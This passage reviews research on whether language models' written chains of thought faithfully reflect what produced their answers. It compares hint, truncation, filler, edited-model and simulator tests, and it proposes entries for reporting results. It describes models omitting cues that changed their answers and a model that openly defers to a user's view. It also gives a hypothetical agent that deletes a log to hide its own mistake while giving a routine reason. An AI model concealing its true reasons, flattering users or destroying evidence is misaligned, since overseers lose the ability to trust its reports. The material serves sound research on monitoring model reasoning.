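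The comparison between the tests is better supported. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the filler and unlearning tests using only chains with no hint-related words, and the overall pattern held. They also tried GPT-4o as a judge on the same 100 chains, where its precision was 80%, but they did not rerun faithful@k with it.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test is useful for measuring whether a model reports a known influence, but doesn't measure faithfulness. In their view, a chain of thought can accurately reflect the model's reasoning even if it leaves out the hint, and one that mentions the hint may still misdescribe the rest of the reasoning.

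Barez and colleagues disagree. They call a chain faithful only if its steps are relevant to the answer, the answer depends on those steps, the reasoning is sound, and the chain is complete. A complete chain discloses every critical cause of the answer, but not every internal operation. If the professor's hint changed the answer, a chain that omits it is incomplete and therefore unfaithful. They accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but argue that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still dangerous.

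Jia and colleagues are equally strict and require the prompt to influence the answer only through the chain of thought. Under either definition, mixed reliance fails if the unstated part was important.

Both sides can accept that the wool paragraph and the professor line each affected the answer in the professor example, and that the chain mentions only the wool. They disagree about how much an explanation has to let a reader predict. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that a chain has enough detail if an outside observer could use it to reproduce the model's answer. The wool paragraph meets that standard, because anyone who reads it would predict C. Barez and colleagues want a complete chain to help people understand or predict the model's behaviour more generally. The wool paragraph is not enough for that, because nobody could predict from it that the model would have chosen differently if the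 professor had favoured the fan.

This part of the dispute is about which standard to adopt, so no experiment can settle it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, a 2026 analysis that appears to deal mainly with explanations that identify important input features, reaches a related conclusion about faithfulness criteria in general. It argues that the disagreement is best explained by the different ways researchers fill in one incomplete requirement, rather than by rival theories of faithfulness or different indicators of a single fixed requirement. "Accurately represents the reasoning process" is incomplete in this way because it doesn't specify which influences an explanation must include or how large they must be.

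Why models omit hints from their stated reasoning is an empirical question. Zaman and Srivastava attribute much of the apparent unfaithfulness to tight token limits, but faithful@k gives the model more attempts, not a higher token limit for each one. Anthropic reports that chains of thought that omitted the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't seem to be the main reason in those cases. Training may matter more. Barez and colleagues cite Chua and Evans, who found that DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason at length, mentioned hints 59% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3 did so 7% of the time.

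Zaman and Srivastava also recognize that "incomplete" covers two situations. A model might follow one line of reasoning that includes the hint and not write that part down. Or it might follow several lines at once, only one of which includes the hint, and write down a different one. The second is a form of mixed reliance, and they acknowledge that faithful@k can't distinguish it from the first. "Incomplete" therefore describes the wool paragraph better than "unfaithful" does, but it doesn't specify whether the missing part was a detail of the stated argument or a separate reason for the answer.

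### The case for a verdict

The best argument for a binary label is that people eventually have to turn even the most detailed measurement into a yes-or-no decision. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes explanations as a way to help users decide whether and how to rely on a model's output. A doctor who reads a model's reasoning either accepts it or orders another test, and a company either deploys a monitoring system or doesn't.

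That argument supports having a cut-off, but the right cut-off depends on the decision. Suppose an estimate puts the chance that an undisclosed influence changed the answer at 20%. If missing such an influence would be 50 times as bad as having to do a further check, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 2%, so the doctor should check. If missing it would be only twice as bad, checking is worthwhile only above 50%, so a student revising for a physics quiz can skip it. The two readers make opposite decisions about the same chain of thought, even though the model produced the answer in the same way for both.

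The purpose of a verdict can also determine which property the cut-off should apply to. Barez and colleagues discuss a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying the answer from similar training cases but explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation may help a doctor verify this diagnosis, however the model reached it. But it could mislead someone who wants to know whether the model will diagnose the next patient correctly, because copying may fail on an unusual case. The doctor needs the stated medicine to be sound, while the person assessing the model needs the copying to be disclosed, and a single label can't cover both.

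Barez and colleagues explain that supporters of monitoring models for misbehaviour also see value in a chain that isn't fully faithful, provided it reveals some information about a harmful intention. A monitor could therefore reasonably rely on a chain that fails the hint test, as long as it discloses the kind of information the monitor is looking for.

Researchers can derive a verdict from a description once they know what the verdict is for, but they can't recover the description from the verdict. Barez and colleagues also describe what a reader can still learn from a chain that fails their strict definition. They call a chain that rationalizes a biased answer "actively misleading", but one that omits a hidden shortcut "lossy, not false" and useful if other evidence supports it. The wool paragraph fits neither description exactly. It omits a cue that changed the answer, as a rationalization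 does, but the physics it states is true and also helped to produce the answer.

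## How do the tests perform when the true computation is known?

When the hint, filler and unlearning tests disagree about a chain of thought, telling which to trust requires knowing how the model reached its answer, and usually nobody knows that. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines its task as deciding whether a chain reflects the model's internal reasoning, and the first obstacle it lists is that nobody can observe that reasoning.

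Researchers have therefore checked new tests against substitutes. Jia and colleagues used hint acknowledgement, which measures disclosure. Checking against an older test can also mislead. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* reports a score that correlated at 0.87 with a standard step-removal score but performed at chance against human labels. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) argues that human judgements of faithfulness may also be unsound, because people can see little of what happens inside a model.

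A better check would use cases where the computation is known.

### How AUROC scores a test

Many of these comparisons use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose a test gives three faithful chains scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two unfaithful chains scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The faithful chain scores higher in five of the six possible faithful-unfaithful pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half a pair.

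Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a lower value means the test tends to score unfaithful chains above faithful ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a test with a perfect AUROC of 1 could still give a chain 0.4 when its text had supplied 80% of the support for the answer.

### Tasks whose outputs reveal the computation

*Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) introduces BonaFide, a benchmark built from tasks whose outputs show which intermediate computation must have occurred.

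In an invented example, a prompt lists 30 pupils with their locker numbers, then gives a random four-digit code for each locker. The model has to find Mira's code. Mira has locker 17, which has code 4821, and the code for locker 23 is 9045.

Suppose the model writes that Mira has locker 23, then answers 4821. Only locker 17 leads to that code, so unless the model guessed, it must have found the right locker without writing it down. The stated step is unfaithful. If it writes locker 23 but answers 9045, the answer is wrong but the step is faithful, because nothing else in the prompt connects Mira with 9045.

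If the model writes locker 17 and answers 4821, the output is less informative. The model probably used locker 17, but the output doesn't show whether it read that number in its own text or looked it up again in the prompt.

BonaFide contains 3,066 labelled chains from 10 models on 13 tasks, and an extended version on Hugging Face has about 19,500 rows. Most of the tests that Gur-Arieh and colleagues evaluated performed close to chance. The best test on whole chains had an AUROC of 0.70, meaning it correctly ranked about seven in ten pairs of chains with different labels. A different test was best on single steps, with an AUROC of 0.59. According to *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found AUROCs below chance for tests that perturb the reasoning, the family that includes early answering.

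### What such labels can say about mixed reliance

Calculating an AUROC requires two classes, so a partly faithful chain has to be labeled faithful or unfaithful, or left out. Labeling it faithful lowers a test's score for detecting the unstated part of the computation, while labeling it unfaithful lowers the score for detecting real reliance on the text.

Mixed cases are also hard to label. Suppose the locker prompt adds that the caretaker thinks Mira's code is 4821. A model that writes locker 17 and answers 4821 may have used the lookup, the caretaker's suggestion or both. If the caretaker suggested a wrong code instead, the model's answer would show which source prevailed, but not how much the other contributed.

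Labelling individual steps doesn't solve this. The model could have used locker 17 while the caretaker's line also raised the probability of 4821 from 70% to 95%. A label on the step records only that the model used locker 17, so a shortcut that operates alongside a genuine step needs its own label.

BonaFide can show whether a test distinguishes cases where the output makes clear which route the model used. If a test fails on those, there is little reason to trust it on cases that mix stated reasoning with a shortcut. But success doesn't show that the test can measure how much each contributed.

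### Early answering on edited models

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to control a model's reasons by changing the facts it relies on. For example, they edited one copy of a model to encode that Rihanna is a researcher and another to encode that she is a lawyer. Both should answer no when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation that she is a researcher is then faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second.

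Each test scores both explanations for the same edited copy. The table shows how often the faithful explanation scored higher, first for Qwen 2.5 7B and then for Gemma 2 9B. The baseline is 0.5.

| Test | Fact checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
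| Added mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |

Early answering scored below 0.5 in six of the eight comparisons and clearly above it in one. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the model may react to the oddness of a truncated explanation as well as to the missing content. Paraphrasing was the most reliable test, significantly beating the baseline in five comparisons, though never by much. No test significantly beat the baseline on the multi-step questions.

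They also tried yes-or-no versions of the tests, which scored far lower. The score for early answering fell from 0.752 to 0.030 on Qwen's fact-checking questions. Much of the drop may come from their formula, which counts a tie as a failure, so a test that gives both explanations the same verdict scores zero, not 0.5.

The labels are accurate only if the edits worked. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava measured how often the edited model assigned a higher probability to the explanation labeled faithful than to the other one. It nearly always did for fact checking, but less than half the time for analogies, so the analogy results mean little. Most of the explanations were also written for the experiment, not generated by the edited models.

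This design avoids mixed reliance by removing cases where two reasons support the same answer, which gives each model a clear label. In "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ___", an unedited model could answer France because both cities are capitals, because each city is in its respective country, or for both reasons. Zaman and Srivastava change the capital of France in one copy of the model so that only the city relation supports the answer France.

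### Human labels in FaithCoT-Bench

Shen and colleagues relied on human judgement. They collected over 1,000 chains from four models on logic, factual, algebra and biomedical questions. Two specialists in language-model reasoning labelled each chain faithful, unfaithful or uncertain, discussed their disagreements, and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. Their final agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect, but this process would produce high agreement even if the labels were wrong.

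None of the labels means "partly faithful", and Shen and colleagues leave non-binary labels to future work. The annotators also marked the steps responsible for each failure, but they could only mark problems visible in the text, such as a skipped step. They would probably have called the paragraph about wool faithful, since nothing in it points to the professor.

One published example shows how uncertain these judgements can be. A model was asked what "coma" originally stood for. It traced the word to the Greek for deep sleep, concluded that it never stood for a phrase, and gave the correct answer. The annotators labelled the chain unfaithful for "overturning previous reasoning without giving any explanation". It is hard to see which earlier conclusion the model overturned, and the chain doesn't show how the model found the answer.

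Shen and colleagues scored the tests with F1, which combines the share of flagged chains that are labeled unfaithful with the share of unfaithful chains that the test flags. Early answering averaged 41 out of 100 over 16 combinations of model and question set, and beat random guessing in 13 of them. But about a third of the chains were labeled unfaithful, so a test that flagged every chain would score about 50 on the whole collection. Language models acting as judges usually scored higher, up to 79, but like the annotators, they judged only the text.

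### Where the models are wrong

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* reanalyzed this benchmark and found that the computed scores did not detectably beat chance on wrong answers, and that the step-removal score pointed the wrong way on correct ones. A score similar to early answering, the second score in this table, followed the same pattern.

| Score | All answers | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
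|---|---|---|---|
| Removing single steps | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Change between successive cuts | 0.374 | 0.341 | 0.519 |

These are AUROCs for the two openly available models. The second score measures how much the options' probabilities change on average each time the model receives one more step.

The failure on wrong answers could come from the labels as well as the tests. The labels contain some signal, since a language-model judge still beat chance on wrong answers, and a probe of Llama 3.1 8B's activations reached an AUROC of about 0.67 on that model's chains. But the labels changed considerably between versions of the benchmark. The number of correct answers with unfaithful reasoning fell from 185 in the original paper to 107 in the release that the reanalysis used, although the total number of labelled chains rose from 1,183 to 1,303. The share of unfaithful chains that had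 wrong answers rose from 52% to 69%. The documentation also swapped the codes for correct and wrong answers until late July 2026.

A test's result on one kind of benchmark may not carry over to another, because labels built into an experiment may not describe the same thing as human labels. The reanalysis trained probes to recognize chains in which a model had been told to justify a given answer. In Llama, these probes worked well on similar chains but averaged 0.431 across layers on human-labelled wrong answers. Llama probes trained on unmentioned hints averaged 0.616 on those answers, but the same approach gave only 0.484 with Qwen 2.5 7B.

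### A model with a known share for each route

To check whether a test can measure mixed reliance, researchers would need models in which they had set how much the stated reasoning and the shortcut each contribute. They could train small models on data where a written step and an unstated cue each change the log-odds of the answer by a fixed amount. Suppose the log-odds start at −2 and the step and cue together add 4. The step adds 3 in one model, 2 in another and 1 in a third, and the cue adds the rest. All three models then assign the answer a probability of 88%.

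The researchers would first confirm the weights with the four-condition measurement described earlier, then run every test on all three models. A test that detects relative reliance should rank the models correctly, and one that measures shares should return 75%, 50% and 25%. In some versions, the researchers would also block the written step's positions from attending to the cue, to see whether a test can distinguish the influence of the words from the influence of information stored at their positions.

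No published study appears to have run the tests on a model whose true computation is known. The closest is *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, in which Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained three-layer models on chains such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. The arithmetic wraps around after 96, so −1 becomes 96. If we change the 18 to 50, a model that relies on the written step answers 31, while one that recalculates from the prompt still answers 96.

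They then added random errors to the training data. With errors in 1% of prompts and 10% of written steps, the model first learned to rely on the written step, which made it about 90% accurate. It later switched to the prompt and reached about 99%. In between, it gave the right answer when the prompt and the step agreed, but spread its probability almost evenly over all 97 numbers when they didn't. With errors in 10% of prompts and 10% of steps, it stayed in this mixed phase until training ended.

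This is a real but very small example of the interaction discussed earlier, because changing either the step or the prompt eliminates the model's confidence.

The error rates influence which source the model uses, but they don't determine how much it relies on each. Models trained on different random samples with the same error rates sometimes ended in different phases, and a five-layer model passed through the mixed phase so quickly that it was barely visible. The study didn't use these models to evaluate tests such as early answering.

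A further experiment used problems of the form (a − b) × c, where the model could sometimes tell from c alone that the answer was likely to be 0. On these problems, changing the written value of a − b had less effect on the answer, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that the model bypassed the written step. But when c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever the step contains, so the test would wrongly count a model that relied entirely on its written step as using the shortcut.

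## What should be reported instead of one score or one verdict?

Suppose a test could correctly measure how much a model relied on a written step. Its result still wouldn't show whether the text mentions the shortcut, or whether the shortcut would have worked without the text. An accurate report needs a separate entry for each of these:

- the effect of a known influence through the text
- its effect around the text
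- the interaction between the two
- whether the text discloses the influence
- which answers the researchers scored

Many researchers rely on chains of thought without reporting this much about them. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 whose abstracts mention chain-of-thought reasoning, and had GPT-4o classify excerpts from each. By this classification, 21.7% of the papers made central claims that would fail if a model's stated reasoning did not reflect its computation, including 14 of the 35 medical papers. Barez and colleagues ask researchers to publish a faithfulness assessment alongside any such claim.

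### A report for the professor example

In the earlier invented experiment, the professor favoured the fan, B, and the model, here called model 1, wrote a paragraph in favour of fans without mentioning him. A second invented model, model 2, chooses B with probability 0.10 after the wool paragraph and 0.60 after the fan paragraph, whether or not the prompt contains the professor line. Its fan paragraph opens by citing the professor's opinion. All numbers in this table are invented.

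| Entry | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence score | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total effect of the professor line | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Through the text alone (NIE) | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Around the text alone (NDE) | 0.20 | 0 |
| Interaction | 0.25 | 0 |
| Does the text mention the professor? | No | Yes |
| Answers scored | One question, one pair of chains | One question, one pair of chains |

Both models have the same dependence score, which here is the fall in the probability of B when a researcher replaces the fan paragraph with the wool paragraph and leaves the professor line in place. But in model 2, all of the professor's influence passes through visible text. In model 1, some of it does not pass through the text, and half of the paragraph's effect depends on a line that the paragraph never mentions.

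A hint test would call model 1 unfaithful and model 2 faithful, without showing that model 1's paragraph also had a real effect.

The report should also include the four probabilities behind these entries. With them, a reader can calculate the text's share of the effect with or without the interaction (36% or 71% for model 1), or convert everything to log-odds, neither of which is possible from the 36% alone.

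The last row matters more when a report covers many questions. Pan and Pan recommend stating which population a score describes, and giving scores for both all answers and correct answers when researchers can estimate both. Researchers often can't, because nobody knows how the answer should change after an intervention. In that case, Pan and Pan recommend stating the filter and its limits.

Separate entries also resolve some apparent contradictions. Resck and colleagues cite one study in which models relied more on their reasoning in other languages than in English, and another in which chains of thought in various languages almost never mentioned adversarial hints. They point out that both can be true, because a chain can determine the answer without mentioning a hint.

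*CASE* already reports two of these entries separately. One score measures whether the answer changes when only the chain changes, and another measures whether it changes when only the question changes. *CASE* also reports filler and early-answering scores, but none of the four covers disclosure or the interaction.

### How much of the dependence does the stated support explain?

The effect through the text can be divided further. Suppose a chain about the ice cube opens with an aside that fans keep people cool, then uses trapped air to argue for the wool scarf. The aside may still affect the answer, even though the argument doesn't use it. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) try to measure this kind of dependence in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*.

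They first have another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, draw a graph of which steps support which. For each step, and for the answer, it picks a minimal set of earlier steps that is enough to derive it from the question. They then compare the model's predictions in three contexts: the question with all earlier steps, the question with only the supporting steps, and the question alone. For the answer Y and question q,

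D₁ = D(p(Y | q, all steps) ‖ p(Y | q, supporting steps))

D₂ = D(p(Y | q, supporting steps) ‖ p(Y | q))

unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as before. D₂ is the dependence that the stated support explains, and D₁ is the dependence on other written steps. Suppose there are two options, and the model gives C a probability of 0.95 with all the steps, 0.90 with only the supporting steps and 0.50 with none. Then D₁ is 0.017 and D₂ is 0.368, so the score is 4.3%. Liu and colleagues repeat this calculation for every step and add the results to score the whole chain.

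To test the scores, they gave Qwen3-30B-A3B private information and told it not to reveal that it had any. In one condition, the prompt said that an expert endorsed the model's original answer. In another, it supplied an outline taken from the model's original reasoning. The table gives the scores as percentages, in the order no information / expert's answer / outline.

| Task | Score for the answer | Score for the whole chain |
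|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3.1 / 5.0 / 3.4 | 17.7 / 17.2 / 18.9 |
| Omni-MATH-2 | 2.9 / 6.2 / 4.0 | 19.7 / 19.6 / 20.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (questions that combine several documents) | 5.5 / 7.7 / 6.1 | 26.0 / 24.2 / 32.8 |

As Liu and colleagues expected, the expert's answer raised the score for the answer and the outline raised the score for the whole chain, although the outline had little effect on the mathematics tasks. In a third condition, they told the model in the prompt that an expert considered its original answer wrong, and scored only the cases where the model changed its answer. On MATH, the answer score rose from 0.76% to 1.31%, but with standard errors of 0.47 and 0.88, the difference could easily be chance. The increase was much clearer for Ministral 3 8B on the multi-document questions, where the answer score rose from 14.8% to 32.6%.

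The answer score could also rise without any increase in hidden dependence. The private information is apparently part of the question, so all three contexts contain it. If it makes C likely from the start, the supporting steps add less and D₂ shrinks. In the invented example, halving D₂ and leaving D₁ alone would raise the score from 4.3% to 8.3%. Liu and colleagues report only the ratio for these tests, so it is unclear whether D₁, D₂ or both changed.

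Because the question is in every context, the method measures only dependence among the written steps. If the professor line alone made the model 95% confident in C, with or without reasoning, D₁ and D₂ would both be close to zero and their ratio would mean very little. The score therefore can't replace the entry for effects that bypass the text.

D₁ may also include some hidden computation, because leaving out a step removes the activations at its positions as well as its words, just as truncation does.

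The graph is another source of uncertainty, because its connections are a second model's estimates of which steps follow from which. Liu and colleagues repeated the MATH tests with graphs from GPT-6.1 Terra. The two sets of graphs agreed closely (F1 of 0.92 for their connections), and the effect of the expert's answer remained. But with the new graphs, the outline raised the whole-chain score by only 0.2 points, from 19.7% to 19.8%, which is well within the error.

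The format of the reasoning matters even more. In the main tests, the model had to write numbered steps, each with a subgoal, reasoning and a result. When it could write freely, its answer score on MATH without private information was 9.2%, about three times as high as with numbered steps. The answer score also rose with uncertainty for every model and task (rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.80), so a difference in score between two models may partly reflect a difference in their uncertainty.

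### Does the answer stage add reasoning of its own?

Reasoning models often write a long draft in a thinking block and then a shorter explanation before the final answer. Someone who reads only the draft may miss reasoning that the model adds in the explanation. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures three things separately in six open models.

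*Intra-draft faithfulness* concerns whether steps in the draft affect its conclusion. Xiong and colleagues insert a false step, such as one that restates the options with their letters shifted, and let the model continue the draft. The model passes if it explicitly corrects the mistake and keeps its conclusion, or follows the new lettering and changes its conclusion to match. On the GPQA-Diamond science questions, average pass rates ranged from 46% to 58%. Models usually did better when the inserted step was phrased as a second look at the problem. This phrasing raised QwQ-32B's pass rate for shifted letters from 40% to 69%.

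*Draft reliance* concerns whether the explanation changes the answer. Xiong and colleagues replace the draft's conclusion with a different one, then compare the model's immediate answer with its answer after writing an explanation. On GPQA, the two answers differed in 16% of cases for QwQ, about 30% for four other models and 51% for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

*Draft-answer consistency* is how often the final answer matches the conclusion substituted into the draft. When the new conclusion had no supporting argument, the 7-billion-parameter model followed it 77% of the time if it had to answer immediately, but only 23% of the time if it could explain first. The explanation therefore did more than summarize the draft.

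The measures can differ widely for the same model. On GPQA, QwQ had the highest draft reliance, 84%, and the lowest consistency, 20%. Its explanation rarely changed the answer, but the answer rarely matched the replaced conclusion. The rest of the draft still supported the original answer, so QwQ may have followed that reasoning and ignored the last line. It may also have answered from the question and made little use of the draft.

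"Draft reliance" is a misleading name. Xiong and colleagues interpret a perfect score as showing that the draft alone determines the answer, but a model that ignored its draft and answered from the question both times would also get a perfect score. Researchers should label this entry "whether the explanation changed the answer" and measure the draft's own effect separately.

### Can a reader predict what the model would do?

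Another way to assess a chain of thought is to test what it lets a reader predict. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) give a second model, called the simulator, a question along with the first model's reasoning and answer. The simulator then tries to predict how the first model would answer an altered version of the question.

In one set of tests, the original question contains a cue, such as the line about the Stanford professor, and the altered version leaves it out. If the stated reasoning gives the cue as the basis for the answer, the simulator can predict that the answer will change.

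A simulator might also predict correctly by solving the question itself. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) raises this problem for human readers, who may use their knowledge of the world instead of the explanation. Hase and Potts include a baseline simulator that sees the question and answer but not the reasoning. The difference in accuracy between this baseline and the simulator that sees the reasoning shows how much the reasoning helps.

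They also trained models to write reasoning that makes these predictions easier. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator initially detected 12% of the cases in which a cue had changed the answer. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms in less than 3% of the other cases. In one example, a user asks whether eating her husband's last doughnut was unacceptable and suggests that it wasn't. The trained model writes that it would normally say yes, but "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

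Training Qwen3-235B improved results much more for cues that support an option than for cues that argue against one, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. A combined measure of detections and false alarms rose from 34% to 72% for supporting cues and from 53% to 57% for opposing cues.

Hase and Potts also tried more general changes, such as asking for the least likely option instead of the most likely. They kept only questions where the simulator's own answer differed from the model's, so that the simulator would have to use the reasoning. On the two datasets where training made the reasoning more informative, reading it improved the simulator's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points before training and by 2.4 and 3 points afterwards. On two others, predictions improved only because the model's answers became easier to predict without the reasoning.

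A model writes its reasoning without being told which alteration a reader will ask about. Hase and Potts tested this by putting the cue only in the altered question, so the trained model had no indication of which cue to discuss. A chain of thought that explained how the model would treat an answer hidden in a comment didn't help predict its answer if the altered question cited a professor instead. A predictability score should therefore come with a list of the alterations used to measure it.

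### Is prediction more important than describing causes?

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) treats an explanation as more faithful the better it helps a reader predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. It found that explanations helped with these predictions for every model it evaluated. There is a good practical case for this approach, because people who use a model mostly need to know what it will do next. They can also check a prediction against the model's behaviour, whereas they usually can't check a description of its internal process.

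Claude explained that it added 36 + 59 by carrying the 1, but it actually added the numbers in another way. This difference may not matter to a user who only wants to know what Claude will answer. Carrying the 1 gives the correct answer to any sum, so the user can predict Claude's answers from the explanation as long as Claude adds correctly.

The objection to relying on prediction alone is that a reader can correctly predict an action from a text that omits the main reason for it. Suppose an AI agent writes that it will delete a log file to free disk space, but its main reason is that the log records a mistake it made earlier. A reader can correctly predict that the agent will delete the file. But the stated reason makes the deletion look routine, so a reader who trusts it won't look for the mistake.

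Predictions about altered situations could expose this. Based on the stated reason, we would predict that the agent would still delete the file if the disk were just as full but the log contained no mistake, and it might not. As researchers test more alterations, an explanation that keeps predicting the agent's behavior correctly is therefore more likely to describe its causes. But the number of possible alterations is unlimited, and researchers would have to suspect the hidden reason before they thought of testing a log without the mistake.

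Good predictions also don't show that the written reasoning affected the answer, since a model that writes "I'm following the professor" may still take the answer straight from the prompt.

A report should include both kinds of entry. If only one fits, the entry on prediction under relevant alterations is probably more useful to someone deciding whether to use a model for a familiar task. Someone investigating possible misconduct needs the entry on causes more, because the reason for an action may be what makes it a problem.

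### Which entries require access to the model?

Outsiders can measure several of these entries without access to the model's weights, although some require more control than a company may allow.

| Entry | What researchers need |
|---|---|
| Total effect of a known influence | Answers with and without it |
| Disclosure of that influence | The full written reasoning |
| Prediction on altered inputs | The reasoning and the answers to both versions |
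| Effects through and around the text, and their interaction | Control over the reasoning that the model reads |
| Whether the answer stage adds reasoning | The ability to force an immediate answer |
| Dependence that the stated support explains | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every token |
| Prompt information stored at the reasoning positions | The model's activations |

Measuring the effects through and around the text requires prefilling, which some providers don't allow. If a provider allows prefilling but doesn't report probabilities, researchers can estimate each of the four probabilities by sampling many answers. With 400 answers per condition and probabilities near 0.5, each estimate has a standard error of 0.025, and the interaction, which combines all four, has a standard error of 0.05. That is small enough to detect the interaction of 0.25 in model 1, but not an interaction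 of 0.05.

Unknown influences are harder to report. Barez and colleagues conclude that outsiders can detect biased rationalizations by adding hints or reordering options, and silently corrected errors by reading the text closely. But when a model uses a latent shortcut, such as a memorized pattern, its reasoning can be coherent throughout, and the only detection methods they list for this case require access to the model's internals. An outsider's report should therefore name the influences it tested, so that readers don't take a negative result to mean that no influences were present.
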